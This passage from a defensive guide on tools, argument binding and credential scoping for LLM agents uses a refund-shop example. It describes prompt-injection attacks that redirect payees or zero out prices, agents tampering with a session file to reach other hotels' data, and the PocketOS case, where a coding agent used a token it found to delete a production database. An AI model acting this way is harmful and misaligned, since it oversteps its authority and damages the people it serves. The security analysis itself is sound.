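Steps that always occur together belong in one tool, so that the agent can't perform only some of them. Salesforce considers a set of tools too fine-grained if the agent has to call them in a prescribed order to achieve anything, and suggests asking whether one call gives a useful result by itself. AWS's MCP guide recommends merging tools when a common workflow takes three or more calls. For example, `create_and_setup_issue` creates an issue, labels it and assigns it to someone. Both companies give this advice mainly to make agents more reliable, since long chains of calls tend to fail.

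For security, it is better to combine two steps in one tool only if they always go together, not just "commonly", which is AWS's threshold. If they only usually go together, the combined tool needs an optional argument for the exceptions, and each optional argument gives a compromised agent another choice. Suppose some of the shop's refunds come with a 10-euro voucher. Adding an optional voucher amount to `refund_order` would let the agent attach a voucher to every refund, so vouchers should have their own tool. AWS suggests splitting tools with more than eight arguments, but gives priority to bundling when the two aims conflict. A developer worried about the worst case has reason to give priority to splitting instead.

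Merging steps into one tool can also go too far. Salesforce's example is a tool that creates a sales lead, scores it and assigns it to a salesperson, so that the agent can't intervene between steps. This is partly useful, because it stops a compromised agent from interfering. But a properly working agent can't stop the process when the score looks wrong, so the server's code has to catch such problems.

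Merging tools is also worthwhile when it keeps intermediate data away from the model. Block describes an agent that called `get_user` and received a large record just to pass the username to `upload_file`. In the improved version, the server looks up the user and returns a success or failure message. This saves tokens, and the rest of the record can't turn up in an email the model writes later.

Merging reads can have the opposite effect if the server passes everything on to the model. Anthropic also recommends replacing `get_customer_by_id`, `list_transactions` and `list_notes` with `get_customer_context`, which returns all of a customer's recent and relevant information at once. In the shop, an agent that needed only a name would also receive the customer's purchases and the staff's notes. A compromised agent could collect this information on 600 customers with 600 calls, instead of the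 1,800 it would need with the separate tools.

The strongest reason to merge several steps into one tool is that a condition must hold across all of them. Law Zava wants services to offer operations that express what a business means to do, such as `transferFunds`, instead of `updateBalance`. To move 50 euros with `updateBalance`, an agent has to lower one balance and raise another, and the service can't check whether the two changes match. With `transferFunds`, the service can check the whole transfer and reject an invalid one without relying on the agent's reasoning.

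Likewise, only code that handles both the payment and the order's status can enforce the shop's rule that each order gets at most one refund, especially if two refund requests arrive at the same moment. Such rules can also protect privacy. AWS's MCP guide suggests a `process_patient_data` tool that checks patient records against US health-privacy law, removes identifying details and converts the format. If each step had its own tool, an agent could skip the removal step and pass on records with names in them.

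A task-level tool can't verify that anyone asked for the task. As Law Zava notes, a cancellation may satisfy every business rule and still be outside the agent's job, and a long series of valid cancellations can be a disaster. The shop would have the same problem if the agent called `refund_order` correctly on 600 orders whose customers hadn't complained.

### Giving each agent one job

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP01 Design agents for specific and atomic tasks* applies the same idea to whole agents. It recommends that each agent perform one function, check its input before the model sees it, and return output in a fixed format. Each agent should also have its own tool permissions, so that a compromised one "can't reach beyond its scope". AWS rates the risk of ignoring this advice as medium. It recommends narrow tasks mainly to make agents more predictable, since a model's output varies and can vary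 more when the task is broader.

AWS starts with standing instructions that describe a single capability, and calls this the easiest constraint to enforce. That is doubtful for a compromised agent, which may follow an attacker's instructions instead, so it is the separate permissions that limit the damage.

The shop could have one agent read tickets and write replies, and a second agent, which never sees tickets, issue refunds. Text injected into a ticket would then reach only an agent that can't pay anyone. But the first agent could still send the second a refund request, so the split helps only if something checks that request against the shop's records.

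Having too many tools is another reason to divide an agent. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Tool Abstraction Problem*, Sam Partee of the software company Arcade suggests that an agent with more than 40 tools should probably be two agents, because models choose less accurately from long lists. The support agent needs only a few tools, so the shop keeps it as one agent and redesigns the tools.

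### The shop's new tools

The shop replaces its three tools with four:

- `run_query(sql)` becomes `get_customer(customer_id)` and `get_order(order_id)`.
- `issue_refund(account, amount)` becomes `refund_order(order_id, amount)`.
- `send_email(to, body)` becomes `reply_to_ticket(ticket_id, text)`.

The two lookups stay separate because many tickets require only the order. `refund_order` combines the check, the payment and the change of status, as in the table of four designs. `reply_to_ticket` sends the text to the customer who opened the ticket, so the model no longer supplies an address. The shop withdraws the old tools on the same day, and the worst case for one hour changes as follows:

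| Operation | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | €3,000,000 | €3,000,000 |
| Reading customer records | €400,000 | €6,000 |
| Deleting customer records | €40,000 | €0 |
| Sending email | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Total | €3,470,000 | €3,036,000 |

An hour of lookups now exposes at most 600 customers, and none of the new tools deletes anything. Both improvements depend on the new tools having no serious bugs, because the shop kept the old database credential.

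The table understates the benefit of the four single-purpose tools. It doesn't show that the shop can list everything the agent can do through them, which it could never do for `run_query`.

The figure for email has not changed, because the agent could still send 600 fraudulent replies if the shop has that many tickets on file. It can no longer send them to people who have never written to the shop, but an attacker who files a ticket can still try to have other customers' details sent to him in the reply.

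Refunds still account for almost the whole total. Money now goes only to a card that paid for an order, so a thief would have to buy something first. But the model still sets the amount, up to the payment service's limit of 5,000 euros. The shop has far more than 600 orders, so the limit of one refund per order doesn't reduce the number of refunds in an hour. Some customers might return mistaken refunds, but the shop can't count on it.

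## Narrowing the arguments a tool accepts and the data it returns

The shop's four new tools limit what the agent can do, but the model still fills in their arguments. An attacker who can influence the amount of a refund can do damage with the refund tool alone.

### Same tool, same amount, different payee

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay 100 dollars to the recipient named in a particular bill. The agent has to read the bill and call the payment tool, but an attacker has planted text in another source instructing it to pay a different account. The agent then calls the expected tool with the expected amount and sends the money to the attacker. The paper calls this within-tool hijacking, an attack that keeps the permitted tool but changes one of its arguments.

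Taking tools away from the agent can't stop an attack that uses only tools the task needs. Li and colleagues compared the calls required by the task and the attack in 629 pairs from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks and attacks for agents. In 85 pairs, the attack used only tools that the task also needed. Banking tasks accounted for 42 of the 85.

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended AgentDojo with 144 cases of this kind and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's value appeared in a tool call that ran. With no defence, 93.06 percent of attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, and 57.64 percent against GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions, the rates were 69.44 and 59.72 percent respectively. A stronger model might do better, but the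 attack is hard to notice because agents routinely look up payees and addresses in outside material.

### Lists and limits

The simplest way to narrow an argument is to have the server reject values outside a fixed set. MCP Toolbox, Google's software for connecting databases to agents over the Model Context Protocol, lets developers list the values an argument may take, or set a minimum and maximum if it is a number. Developers can also list excluded values, the approach Saltzer and Schroeder advised against.

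A tool should also accept only a fixed list of fields. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that the security company built as a demonstration. Customers could use its update tool to change their reservations, but the tool also accepted the price field, and a prompt injection set the cost of a trip to $0. According to Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*, the lookup tool, which was meant to fetch one booking, accepted several booking numbers in one request and returned card details along with the bookings. Limiting the update tool to the few fields a customer may change and the lookup tool to one booking number would have prevented the free trip and the bulk lookup.

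A maximum amount lowers *v*, the loss per object in the worst-case sum, and a cap on the rows in a result lowers *k*, the number of objects per call. Starburst, whose software lets agents query large collections of data, caps the size of a result, and queries that exceed the cap fail. Such a cap protects less if the agent can request the next page. At 20 records a page, 600 calls would still return 12,000 customers.

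Lists of permitted values and maximums don't do much to restrict who receives a refund. The shop has 40,000 customers, so a list of permitted accounts would still let a compromised agent send a refund to any of 39,999 wrong accounts.

### Fixed queries and identifiers from the session

Database tools vary widely in which SQL statements they let an agent run. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists an `execute_sql` tool that runs any valid statement, including those that change the database's structure or its users' permissions. Google Cloud's *Tools Overview* for BigQuery, a data-analysis service, lists a tool of the same name that accepts only `SELECT` statements. A compromised agent can't delete anything with the BigQuery tool, but it can read any data its credential gives it access to.

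With MCP Toolbox, a developer can write the query in advance and leave only a few values open. Google's documentation calls it "highly dangerous" to let a model run arbitrary queries in production. If the shop let customers chat with its agent after logging in, it could offer this tool:

```yaml
kind: tools
name: list_my_orders
type: postgres-sql
source: shop-db
description: Lists the customer's latest orders.
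statement: |
  SELECT order_id, ordered_on, status, total
  FROM orders
  WHERE customer_id = $1
  ORDER BY ordered_on DESC
  LIMIT 20
parameters:
  - name: customer_id
    type: string
    description: Filled in by the server
    authServices:
      - name: shop-login
        field: sub
```

The database receives the value for `$1` separately from the query, so it treats any SQL in an argument as text and never runs it. Toolbox also has template parameters, which it inserts directly into the query so that the model can choose a table or column. These make SQL injection possible, and Google advises developers to pair them with a list of allowed values.

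The last four lines of the example matter most for security. Google's *AuthServices* explains that the server checks the user's login token, replaces the argument with a field from the token (here `sub`, the user's ID) and rejects the call if the token is invalid, so the model cannot control whose orders the query returns. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* shows the same method for a user ID and for the ID of the user's organisation. Oracle's *Database Session Identity and Role Propagation* describes passing the signed-in user's identity to the database, which can then filter the rows itself.

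Argument binding means fixing where an argument's value may come from, so that the model can't choose it freely. A more common design lets the model name the customer and has the server check that the user is allowed to see that customer's data. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested both designs in hotel-management software in *The Stochastic Deputy*. The user had access to three hotels and was working on one of them. In one version, the booking tool took a `hotel_id` argument and checked it against the user's access. The user's message gave an ordinary business reason to fetch another hotel's figures. Agents tried to fetch them in 26 of 41 trials, and the tool returned the data all 26 times because the user had access to that hotel.

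Baig and colleagues removed the `hotel_id` argument and took the hotel from the session instead, so no call could name another hotel. They also tried keeping the argument and instructing the agent never to fetch another hotel's data. None of 33 trials leaked data, though that result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 10 percent. How well an instruction works also depends on the model. Three GPT-5.6 models declined the request for another hotel's data in all 15 trials without the instruction, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 27 of 36 more blatant injections.

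The session has to reach the server in a form the agent can't alter. In 12 of the 56 trials without `hotel_id`, agents got the other hotel's data by tampering with the unsigned file that told the server which hotel was in use. For tools that have to cover several hotels, Baig and colleagues let the agent pick from the hotels the user may see. This brings back the weakness they measured, but only within that list.

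### Values from a named source

A login session doesn't contain the payee of a bill, and the user wants the agent to find it in the bill. The model therefore has to fill in the argument, and the server, or a program in front of it, has to check where the value came from. Li and colleagues' system, ToolFence, makes this check in several steps.

Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate language model receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It writes a list of permissions for this task. Each permission names a tool, the stage of the task at which the agent may use it, how often it may do so, and a binding for each argument. A binding takes one of three forms:

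- The value must match one in the user's request, or in a record that the operator fixed beforehand.
- The value must appear in a named part of the result that a named tool returned during this session.
- The agent may choose the value, because it can't redirect the action.

In the bill-payment example, the amount must be the 100 dollars in the request, the payee must appear in the bill, and the permission allows only one payment.

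A program with no language model in it then compares every call with the list. It rejects payments to any account that isn't in the bill, and it rejects all payments until the agent has read the bill. It marks the permission as taken before the payment runs, so two simultaneous calls can't both use it. The attacker's text may persuade the agent to propose a payment, but nothing the agent reads can add a permission to the list.

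The first list may leave out a step the task needs, such as searching a folder for the bill. Another isolated model then reviews the missing permission. It receives the kind of source each argument would need but not the actual values, so the attacker's account number never reaches it. If this review approves the permission, the agent proposes the call again and the program checks it like any other.

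With Qwen3-max as the agent's model, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2 percent to 0. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 66.3 to 64.3 percent. Most AgentDojo attacks need an extra tool, though, so the drop in attack success doesn't show how much the checks on arguments contribute.

Li and colleagues tested the checks separately on proposed calls, which they recorded from a small model and supplemented with calls they constructed. They classed 285 as unauthorised and 227 as legitimate, and left out 39 that were simply model errors. They then added one check at a time:

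| Checks in force | Unauthorised calls admitted (of 285) | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 254 | 89.12% |
| Tool name and source of each value | 231 | 81.05% |
| The same, plus stage of the task | 118 | 41.40% |
| The same, plus a budget on uses | 5 | 1.75% |

No combination of checks refused a legitimate call. The source check stopped only 23 calls, but much of its apparent weakness in the table comes from the mix of calls tested. Li and colleagues deliberately added two kinds of violation, calls at the wrong stage and repeats of a call whose budget was used up. The stage check and the budget each stopped exactly 113 calls, so these counts probably reflect how many such calls the test contained.

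Their ablation, which removed one part of the system at a time, gives a better idea of what bindings do. It used Llama-3.3-70B and attacks from Agent Security Bench, another test set, some of them planted in the agent's stored memory. With the full system, 5.1 percent of attacks succeeded. Removing bindings raised that to 24.0 percent, while task completion rose only from 44.3 to 45.0 percent. Removing the review of missing permissions barely affected attack success but reduced task completion to 35.8 percent, below the 40.1 percent the agent reached with no defence.

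ToolFence does much worse against long attacks that spread their text over several records, such as emails, calendar entries and search results. These attacks succeeded 29.4 percent of the time with Qwen3-max and 38.3 percent with Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 76.3 and 82.1 percent without a defence. Each record makes the harmful step seem a little more necessary to the task, until the reviewing model grants an overly broad permission.

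The five unauthorised calls that passed every check in the table all came from one AgentDojo task. In that task, the user's own request gives the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". Because the number comes from the user, the most trusted source, no check on its origin can catch it. Only a rule about the payee could help, such as a delay before the first payment to a new account.

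### When the source is right and the value is wrong

A value can also come from a trusted source and still not be the one the user meant. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to send a summary to the user's manager but picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check on origin alone admitted all 50 test cases of this kind. The paper's system, which also compares each value with the user's request, admitted none. The test conditions were favourable, because the researchers supplied the correct interpretation of each request instead of relying on a model to infer it.

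Requiring every value to appear word for word in the request also stopped all 50, but it blocked 16 of 50 legitimate tasks because the user had written something like "my manager" instead of an address. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off. Their defence works out from the request which sources may set each argument, then traces each value back to its source. It cut the attack success rate on Qwen3.6-27B from 93.06 to 9.03 percent, but the share of tasks completed without an attack also fell, from 90.28 to 82.64 percent. CaMeL, a stricter system they also tested, let through 0.69 percent of attacks but completed 43.75 percent of the tasks.

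Bindings should name a field as well as a tool because, as *Agenra* (2026) points out, a trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. For example, a bank's list of past payments contains both account numbers recorded by the bank and notes typed by the senders.

Someone also has to decide which arguments are sensitive enough to bind. When Ameur and colleagues tried to infer this from the names and context of arguments in other companies' tools, they missed 25.9 percent of the sensitive ones. A tool's developer already knows which arguments are sensitive, for example the one that sets where the money goes in a payment tool, and can mark them in the schema.

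Free text is the hardest argument to narrow. In the main test of Ameur and colleagues' system, none of the 134 attacks on arguments such as recipients and file paths succeeded, but 24 of the 32 attacks on content did, including all those on email subjects and file contents. An agent has to compose such text from what it has read, so the system allows content arguments to include values from documents. An attacker's words can therefore reach a legitimate recipient.

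### Returning fewer fields and rows

An agent can leak only what it has read or can guess, so developers who can't control what it writes can still limit leaks by having its tools return less data.

Leaving that choice to the model doesn't work well. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 1,182 tasks that involved no attacker and could each be solved with a limited set of data. In the tests about fields, the tool accepted either the names of the few fields required or an asterisk for all of them. Llama-3.2-3B collected sensitive data the task didn't need in 6.77 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 51.95 percent. Agents that completed more tasks mostly overcollected more, though GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many as Claude Sonnet 4 and overcollected in only 20.56 percent of cases. Instructions in the prompt prevented only a small part of the overcollection.

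The server should therefore choose the fields. One of Google's examples for MCP Toolbox looks up a user's flights with `SELECT *`, which returns every column of the table, including any that someone adds later. The shop's query names four columns, so the agent can't read a new column until a developer adds it to the query. In Tenable's demonstration, a query like the shop's would have kept the card numbers from the agent.

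Developers can also mask personal data at a single point that every result passes through, which protects the data even if someone later writes a tool carelessly. Baig and colleagues did this in the hotel software. In the 500 records they checked, every phone number was masked and every date of birth was reduced to a year. They left guests' names visible because reception staff need them. The software selects data to mask by column name, so it would miss a phone number in a column called `notes`.

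Each table in a query needs its own filter, because a query that combines tables can otherwise return rows the developer thought were excluded. In the hotel database, a query could correctly select one hotel's bookings and then attach guest details from a second, unfiltered table. For one pair of tables, 15.72 percent of rows led to a record belonging to another hotel, and all of those records that Baig and colleagues inspected contained names and phone numbers.

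Arguments can leak data too, because they go to whoever runs the tool. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found unnecessary personal data in 81 to 88 percent of models' tool calls. For example, a weather service needs only a city, but an agent that knows the user's street address may send that instead. An argument that accepts only city names from a list would prevent this.

### The shop's narrower arguments

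The shop keeps its four tools and changes who decides what:

| Tool | The model chooses | The server supplies or enforces | The tool returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_customer()` | Nothing | The customer who opened the current ticket | Name, delivery address, order numbers |
| `get_order(order_id)` | The order | A fixed query | Items, price, delivery date |
| `refund_order(order_id, amount)` | The order and the amount | The original payment method; at most 150 euros, and never more than the customer paid | Success or failure |
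| `reply_to_ticket(ticket_id, text)` | The ticket and the text | The address of the customer who opened the ticket | Success or failure |

The agent can now refund at most 90,000 euros an hour (600 × 150), down from 3,000,000. The shop's logs showed refunds of up to 310 euros, so staff have to handle those above 150. They also have to help customers who have closed the card they paid with. But the agent can't send money to a "new account number" given in a ticket, even if it tries to.

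The model still supplies the order number, because people also write in about gifts that someone else bought. A compromised agent could therefore refund orders nobody had complained about, and if order numbers run in sequence, it could guess them. `get_order` also has to accept any order number, so it doesn't return names or addresses.

`get_customer` no longer takes an argument. The server gets the open ticket from the ticket system and looks up who opened it. A compromised agent could previously read 600 customer records in an hour, but now each session exposes only one, which the shop values at 10 euros. This limit depends on the shop identifying customers by their login when they open a ticket. If the shop relied on the sender's address on an email, which is easy to forge, an attacker could open a ticket in someone else's name and ask for their details.

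The worst case for email stays at 30,000 euros, but an attacker who opens a ticket and tricks the agent into sending him customer records would now receive only his own.

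## Giving the agent a credential no wider than its tools

The shop's four tools now do little more than the job requires, but the code behind them still logs in to the database as an administrator. This is a risk even though the agent never sees the login, because an agent can end up using a credential that nobody meant it to have. That happened in April at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses.

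### How an agent deleted PocketOS's production database

PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud-hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tries out changes before customers see them. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened next:

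1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit in which Railway stores a customer's data.
2. It went looking for an API token and found, in an unrelated file, the one Crane had created to manage custom domains, the web addresses that point to PocketOS's services.
3. It sent Railway's API the `volumeDelete` request with that token, and Railway deleted the volume, which held both the production database and its backups.

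The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's written safety rules didn't stop the agent. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but if the token had worked only in staging, such a guess would not have harmed production.

On Saturday, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

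In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees about the request but writes that the backups only looked unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the company also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups too.

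Crane also complains that "every token is effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, for one workspace or for one project, and that developers can narrow a project token to one environment. PocketOS had an account token. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

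Both complaints can be true. Railway's narrower tokens give access to fewer projects, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention one that can only manage domains. A token for the staging environment would have protected the production database, but PocketOS presumably needed to manage domains in production, and a production token might still have permitted `volumeDelete`.

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets users choose the projects an agent may reach. He overstates the protection when he writes that, because the server offers only predefined tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The agent at PocketOS could run shell commands, so it didn't need a tool for deleting volumes. If PocketOS had connected the MCP server but left the old token in its file, the agent could still have sent the same request.

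Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that "a credential that does not exist in an agent's context cannot be misused". For an agent like Cursor, "context" has to be understood to include every file its tools can open, because the token at PocketOS was in a file, not in the model's instructions.

### Five limits on a credential

Developers can narrow a credential by operation, object, environment, time and amount. PocketOS's token had no useful limit of any of these kinds:

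| Limit | The token the agent found | A token just wide enough for custom domains |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Anything in Railway's API, including `volumeDelete` | Add or remove a domain |
| Object | Everything in the account | The domains of one project |
| Environment | Staging and production | Production only |
| Time | Long-lived | One hour |
| Amount | No limit | Ten changes |

The limit on operations alone would have prevented the deletion. Limiting the token to the production environment would not have helped, because the database was in production. An expiry time would have helped only if the agent had found the token after it expired, but it protects against every forgotten token, including those with incorrect limits.

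### OAuth scopes and their coarseness

Many online services narrow credentials through OAuth, a standard for giving a program access to an account without giving it the password. Suppose a user connects an agent to her Google account. The agent program sends her to Google's login page, which shows the access the program is requesting. If she agrees, Google issues an access token with one or more scopes, each permitting a fixed set of API methods. The program sends the token with its requests, and Google rejects calls to any method outside the token's scopes.

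A scope usually limits which operations a program may perform, but not the arguments it passes to them. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob. Her bank can ask her only whether the agent may make transfers. Once she agrees, the bank will accept a transfer of any amount to anyone. Most OAuth tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so the bank can't tell a thief from the agent.

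Developers often request more scopes than their tools need. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with those their tools required, and found six connectors with too much access. ChatGPT's Gmail connector could call 50 API methods but needed only 32, and its Google Calendar connector could call 12 but needed only 5. The interface presented both as read-only, but their permissions allowed them to change and delete emails and events. Claude's Gmail and Google Calendar connectors had no excess permissions, though its Google Drive connector had an optional scope for modifying and deleting files.

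### Authorisation that names the object and the amount

An extension to OAuth lets a token carry much more detail. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, the standard known as RFC 9396, explain that scopes can't express a request such as "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". They add a field called `authorization_details`, whose contents each service defines for itself. Their main example authorises a payment of 123.50 euros and names the payee and the payee's bank account. For the cracked kettle, the shop could define something similar:

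```json
{
  "type": "shop_refund",
  "actions": ["refund"],
  "identifier": "order-5512",
  "maximumAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "24.00" }
}
```

The server that issues the token has to reject any request with an unknown type or field, and the service that receives the token has to enforce the details. The shop would need to take the order number and amount from its own records. If it took them from the model, a compromised agent could request authority for any order or amount.

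Developers who combine permissions in this format can grant more access than they intend. A request that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" covers all four combinations. A developer who wants the agent to read contacts and write photos, but not change any contacts, has to send two separate objects.

A program can also use a broad authorisation to get a narrower token. For example, a user might allow a program to see her accounts and make payments, and the program might then get a token that only permits listing accounts. The original authorisation stays broad, so this protects her only if the agent receives the narrow token and can't request another.

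Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that RFC 9396 gives programs no standard way to discover which authorization details a service accepts, so developers have to agree on them in advance. That is easy when one organization runs both the agent and the service, but hard for a general-purpose agent that connects to services its developers have never seen. Zehavi's draft standard would let services publish this information.

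### Tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen

With OAuth, a program normally has to ask the issuing server for a narrower token. *Macaroons*, a paper from Google, introduced a credential that its holder can narrow without asking anyone. Hacking Distributed (2014) describes macaroons as similar to the cookies that keep users logged in to websites, except that a holder can restrict a macaroon before passing it on.

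The method relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the shop has a secret key *K* and issues a macaroon for refunds. The agent program then adds two restrictions, called caveats:

- s₀ = HMAC(K, "refund token 81")
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order = 5512")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires at 15:00")

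Each code is the key for the next. The program passes on the three texts and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The recipient can add another caveat by using s₂ as a key, but removing "expires at 15:00" would require s₁. When someone presents the macaroon, the shop uses *K* to recompute the chain, compares the result with the final code and checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

The agent program has to narrow the macaroon before the model can use it, because a compromised agent with the original would have no reason to restrict it. Caveats also don't count uses, so a macaroon that allows refunds of up to 24 euros would allow many such refunds unless the shop kept a tally. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use macaroons, although they can carry OAuth's usual fields, such as an expiry time. If a macaroon contains several expiry times, the earliest applies.

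Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a token that lets one seller charge a customer's card up to a maximum total before an expiry time, without learning the card number. The agent can revoke the token at any time. According to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*, it also stops working when it reaches its amount limit.

These limits protect the customer mainly from the seller or from anyone who steals the token. In Stripe's design, the agent chooses the seller and the maximum amount when it creates the token, so a compromised agent could create one for $5,000. To prevent this, the developer has to keep token creation in ordinary code that takes the amount from a basket the customer has approved. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* describes wider tokens from Visa and Mastercard, which depend on the customer's intent but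 work at any seller that accepts payments from agents.

### What MCP requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current MCP specification, makes authorisation optional. Servers that support it over the web use OAuth. Servers that run on the user's computer and exchange messages directly with the agent program normally take their credentials from the computer's settings. The specification's rules on scopes don't apply to those credentials, so they may be as broad as the one at PocketOS.

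On the web, an agent program "should" request only the scopes it needs, which in technical standards means a strong recommendation but not a requirement. The program usually can't determine those scopes by itself, so it first sends a request without a token. The server replies with an error that ideally lists the necessary scopes. If the error lists none, the program requests every scope on the server's published list.

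Under the specification, a server's published list of scopes is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use. If a developer lists every scope the server supports, programs will ask for all of them. The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance describes an attack that starts this way and gives the attacker a token with scopes such as `files:*` and `admin:*`. It also warns against bundling unrelated permissions to avoid asking the user again later.

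An agent can request more scopes during a task. If it has `files:read` and tries to write a file, the server rejects the call and names `files:write` as the missing scope. The program then requests a new token with both scopes, since the Model Context Protocol recommends keeping the old ones so that earlier operations still work. This procedure never removes scopes, so an agent's authority tends to grow over a long task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that useful agents need authority that can change, but that more consequential changes should be harder to make.

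An agent that works for a company and has no user to ask may give up when a server rejects its call. The shop should have its support agent give up, because the agent has no legitimate need for a fifth tool.

MCP is stricter about where a token works. A server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass them on. If the shop's agent also used a delivery company's MCP server, the delivery company's server couldn't look up orders at the shop with a token it received.

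### Why the service has to make the check

A token's limits have an effect only if some program checks each call against them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined several frameworks for building agents and found that, by default, they limit which tools the model can see but don't check whether each call is authorised.

A check in the framework would help with calls that pass through the framework. But at PocketOS, the agent sent its request to Railway from a shell, which it could have done regardless of what was on its list of tools. Railway was the only place where the request could be reliably rejected, because no other system was certain to receive it.

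Before running a call, the service also has to check that the token allows the requested action and object, as it does with the scoped tokens in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026). The study also tested a broad token that had a valid signature, an expiry time and the name of the task, but no limit on actions or objects. A service that checked only the signature and expiry would accept that token for any action on any object. The researchers wrote the permissions for each task by hand, so the study doesn't show that software can work them out from a user's request. The shop could also write its permissions by hand, because it has so few kinds of task.

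The study also tested tokens tied to a private key. The caller has to sign each request with the key, so a stolen token doesn't work without the key. The service handled all eight test cases correctly, including a stolen token and a copied signature. Tying a token to a key protects against theft but not against a compromised agent, because the agent's own program will sign the calls. This protection would have helped PocketOS only if nobody had left the private key where the agent could find it.

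A call can be illegitimate even when the token's scope is correct. The Model Context Protocol guidance lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks on the server as a mistake. A refund scope allows the agent to make refunds, but it doesn't establish that a particular customer is owed one. This is another case of the confused-deputy problem.

### Passing less authority to a sub-agent

In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, the finance sub-agent could pay because the read-only restriction existed only in the text of the task. If the agent program had put the restriction in the credential, the payment service would have rejected the payment, regardless of what the message to the sub-agent contained.

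A sub-agent's credential should cover only its part of the task. With macaroons, the agent program can restrict the credential by adding caveats before it starts the sub-agent. With OAuth, it can request a token with reduced access. In both cases, the sub-agent must not be able to reach the original credential.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this to coding agents in a system called CapScope. CapScope starts with a prediction of the authority the task will need, made before any repository text or tool output is available. The program that runs the agents turns this prediction into a limit for the whole task. When the main agent delegates work, it states the subtask and the authority it proposes to give in its request, and the sub-agent can only receive authority within that limit.

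An instruction hidden in a file can't raise the ceiling, because CapScope sets the ceiling before the agent reads the file. The instruction might still lead the main agent to give a sub-agent more access than the subtask needs. This matters more when the prediction is generous, so a developer who predicts generously to keep tasks from failing also leaves more room for an attack.

### When scopes become too fine

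Dividing coarse scopes into finer ones can reduce an agent's authority, but users and developers can bypass the finer controls. Slack, the workplace-messaging service, has 84 scopes for the 247 API methods that Zhu and colleagues collected. A service could go further and ask the user to approve each method, or even each call. People soon stop reading such requests, though, and Sharma and colleagues expect them to turn on automatic approval. Developers can similarly avoid choosing narrow scopes by using wildcards such as `files:*`, which cover everything of a certain kind.

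Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests to estimate how often users would have to confirm one. When a language model played the user, granting permission by scope required about a quarter as many confirmations as granting it by method. Even so, 18 to 60 percent of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Real users might behave differently, but someone prompted for every second email is unlikely to read all the prompts carefully.

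Their system, MiniScope, tries to limit the prompts by working out the narrowest set of existing scopes that will do. It reads a service's documentation to find which methods each scope permits. Before acting, the agent submits a plan that lists its intended calls. MiniScope then chooses scopes that cover every call at the lowest total cost:

minimise Σ cost(v) × x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight of a scope depends on how many methods it permits. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the best set of scopes, because several scopes can permit the same call, as they do for 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar.

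If the user approves the chosen scopes, MiniScope gives the agent a temporary token and keeps the real credentials. It checks each call and adds the real credential only if the call is within the approved scopes. Suppose an email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent's new plan then includes a deletion, so MiniScope prompts the user to approve wider access, which gives her a chance to notice the deletion.

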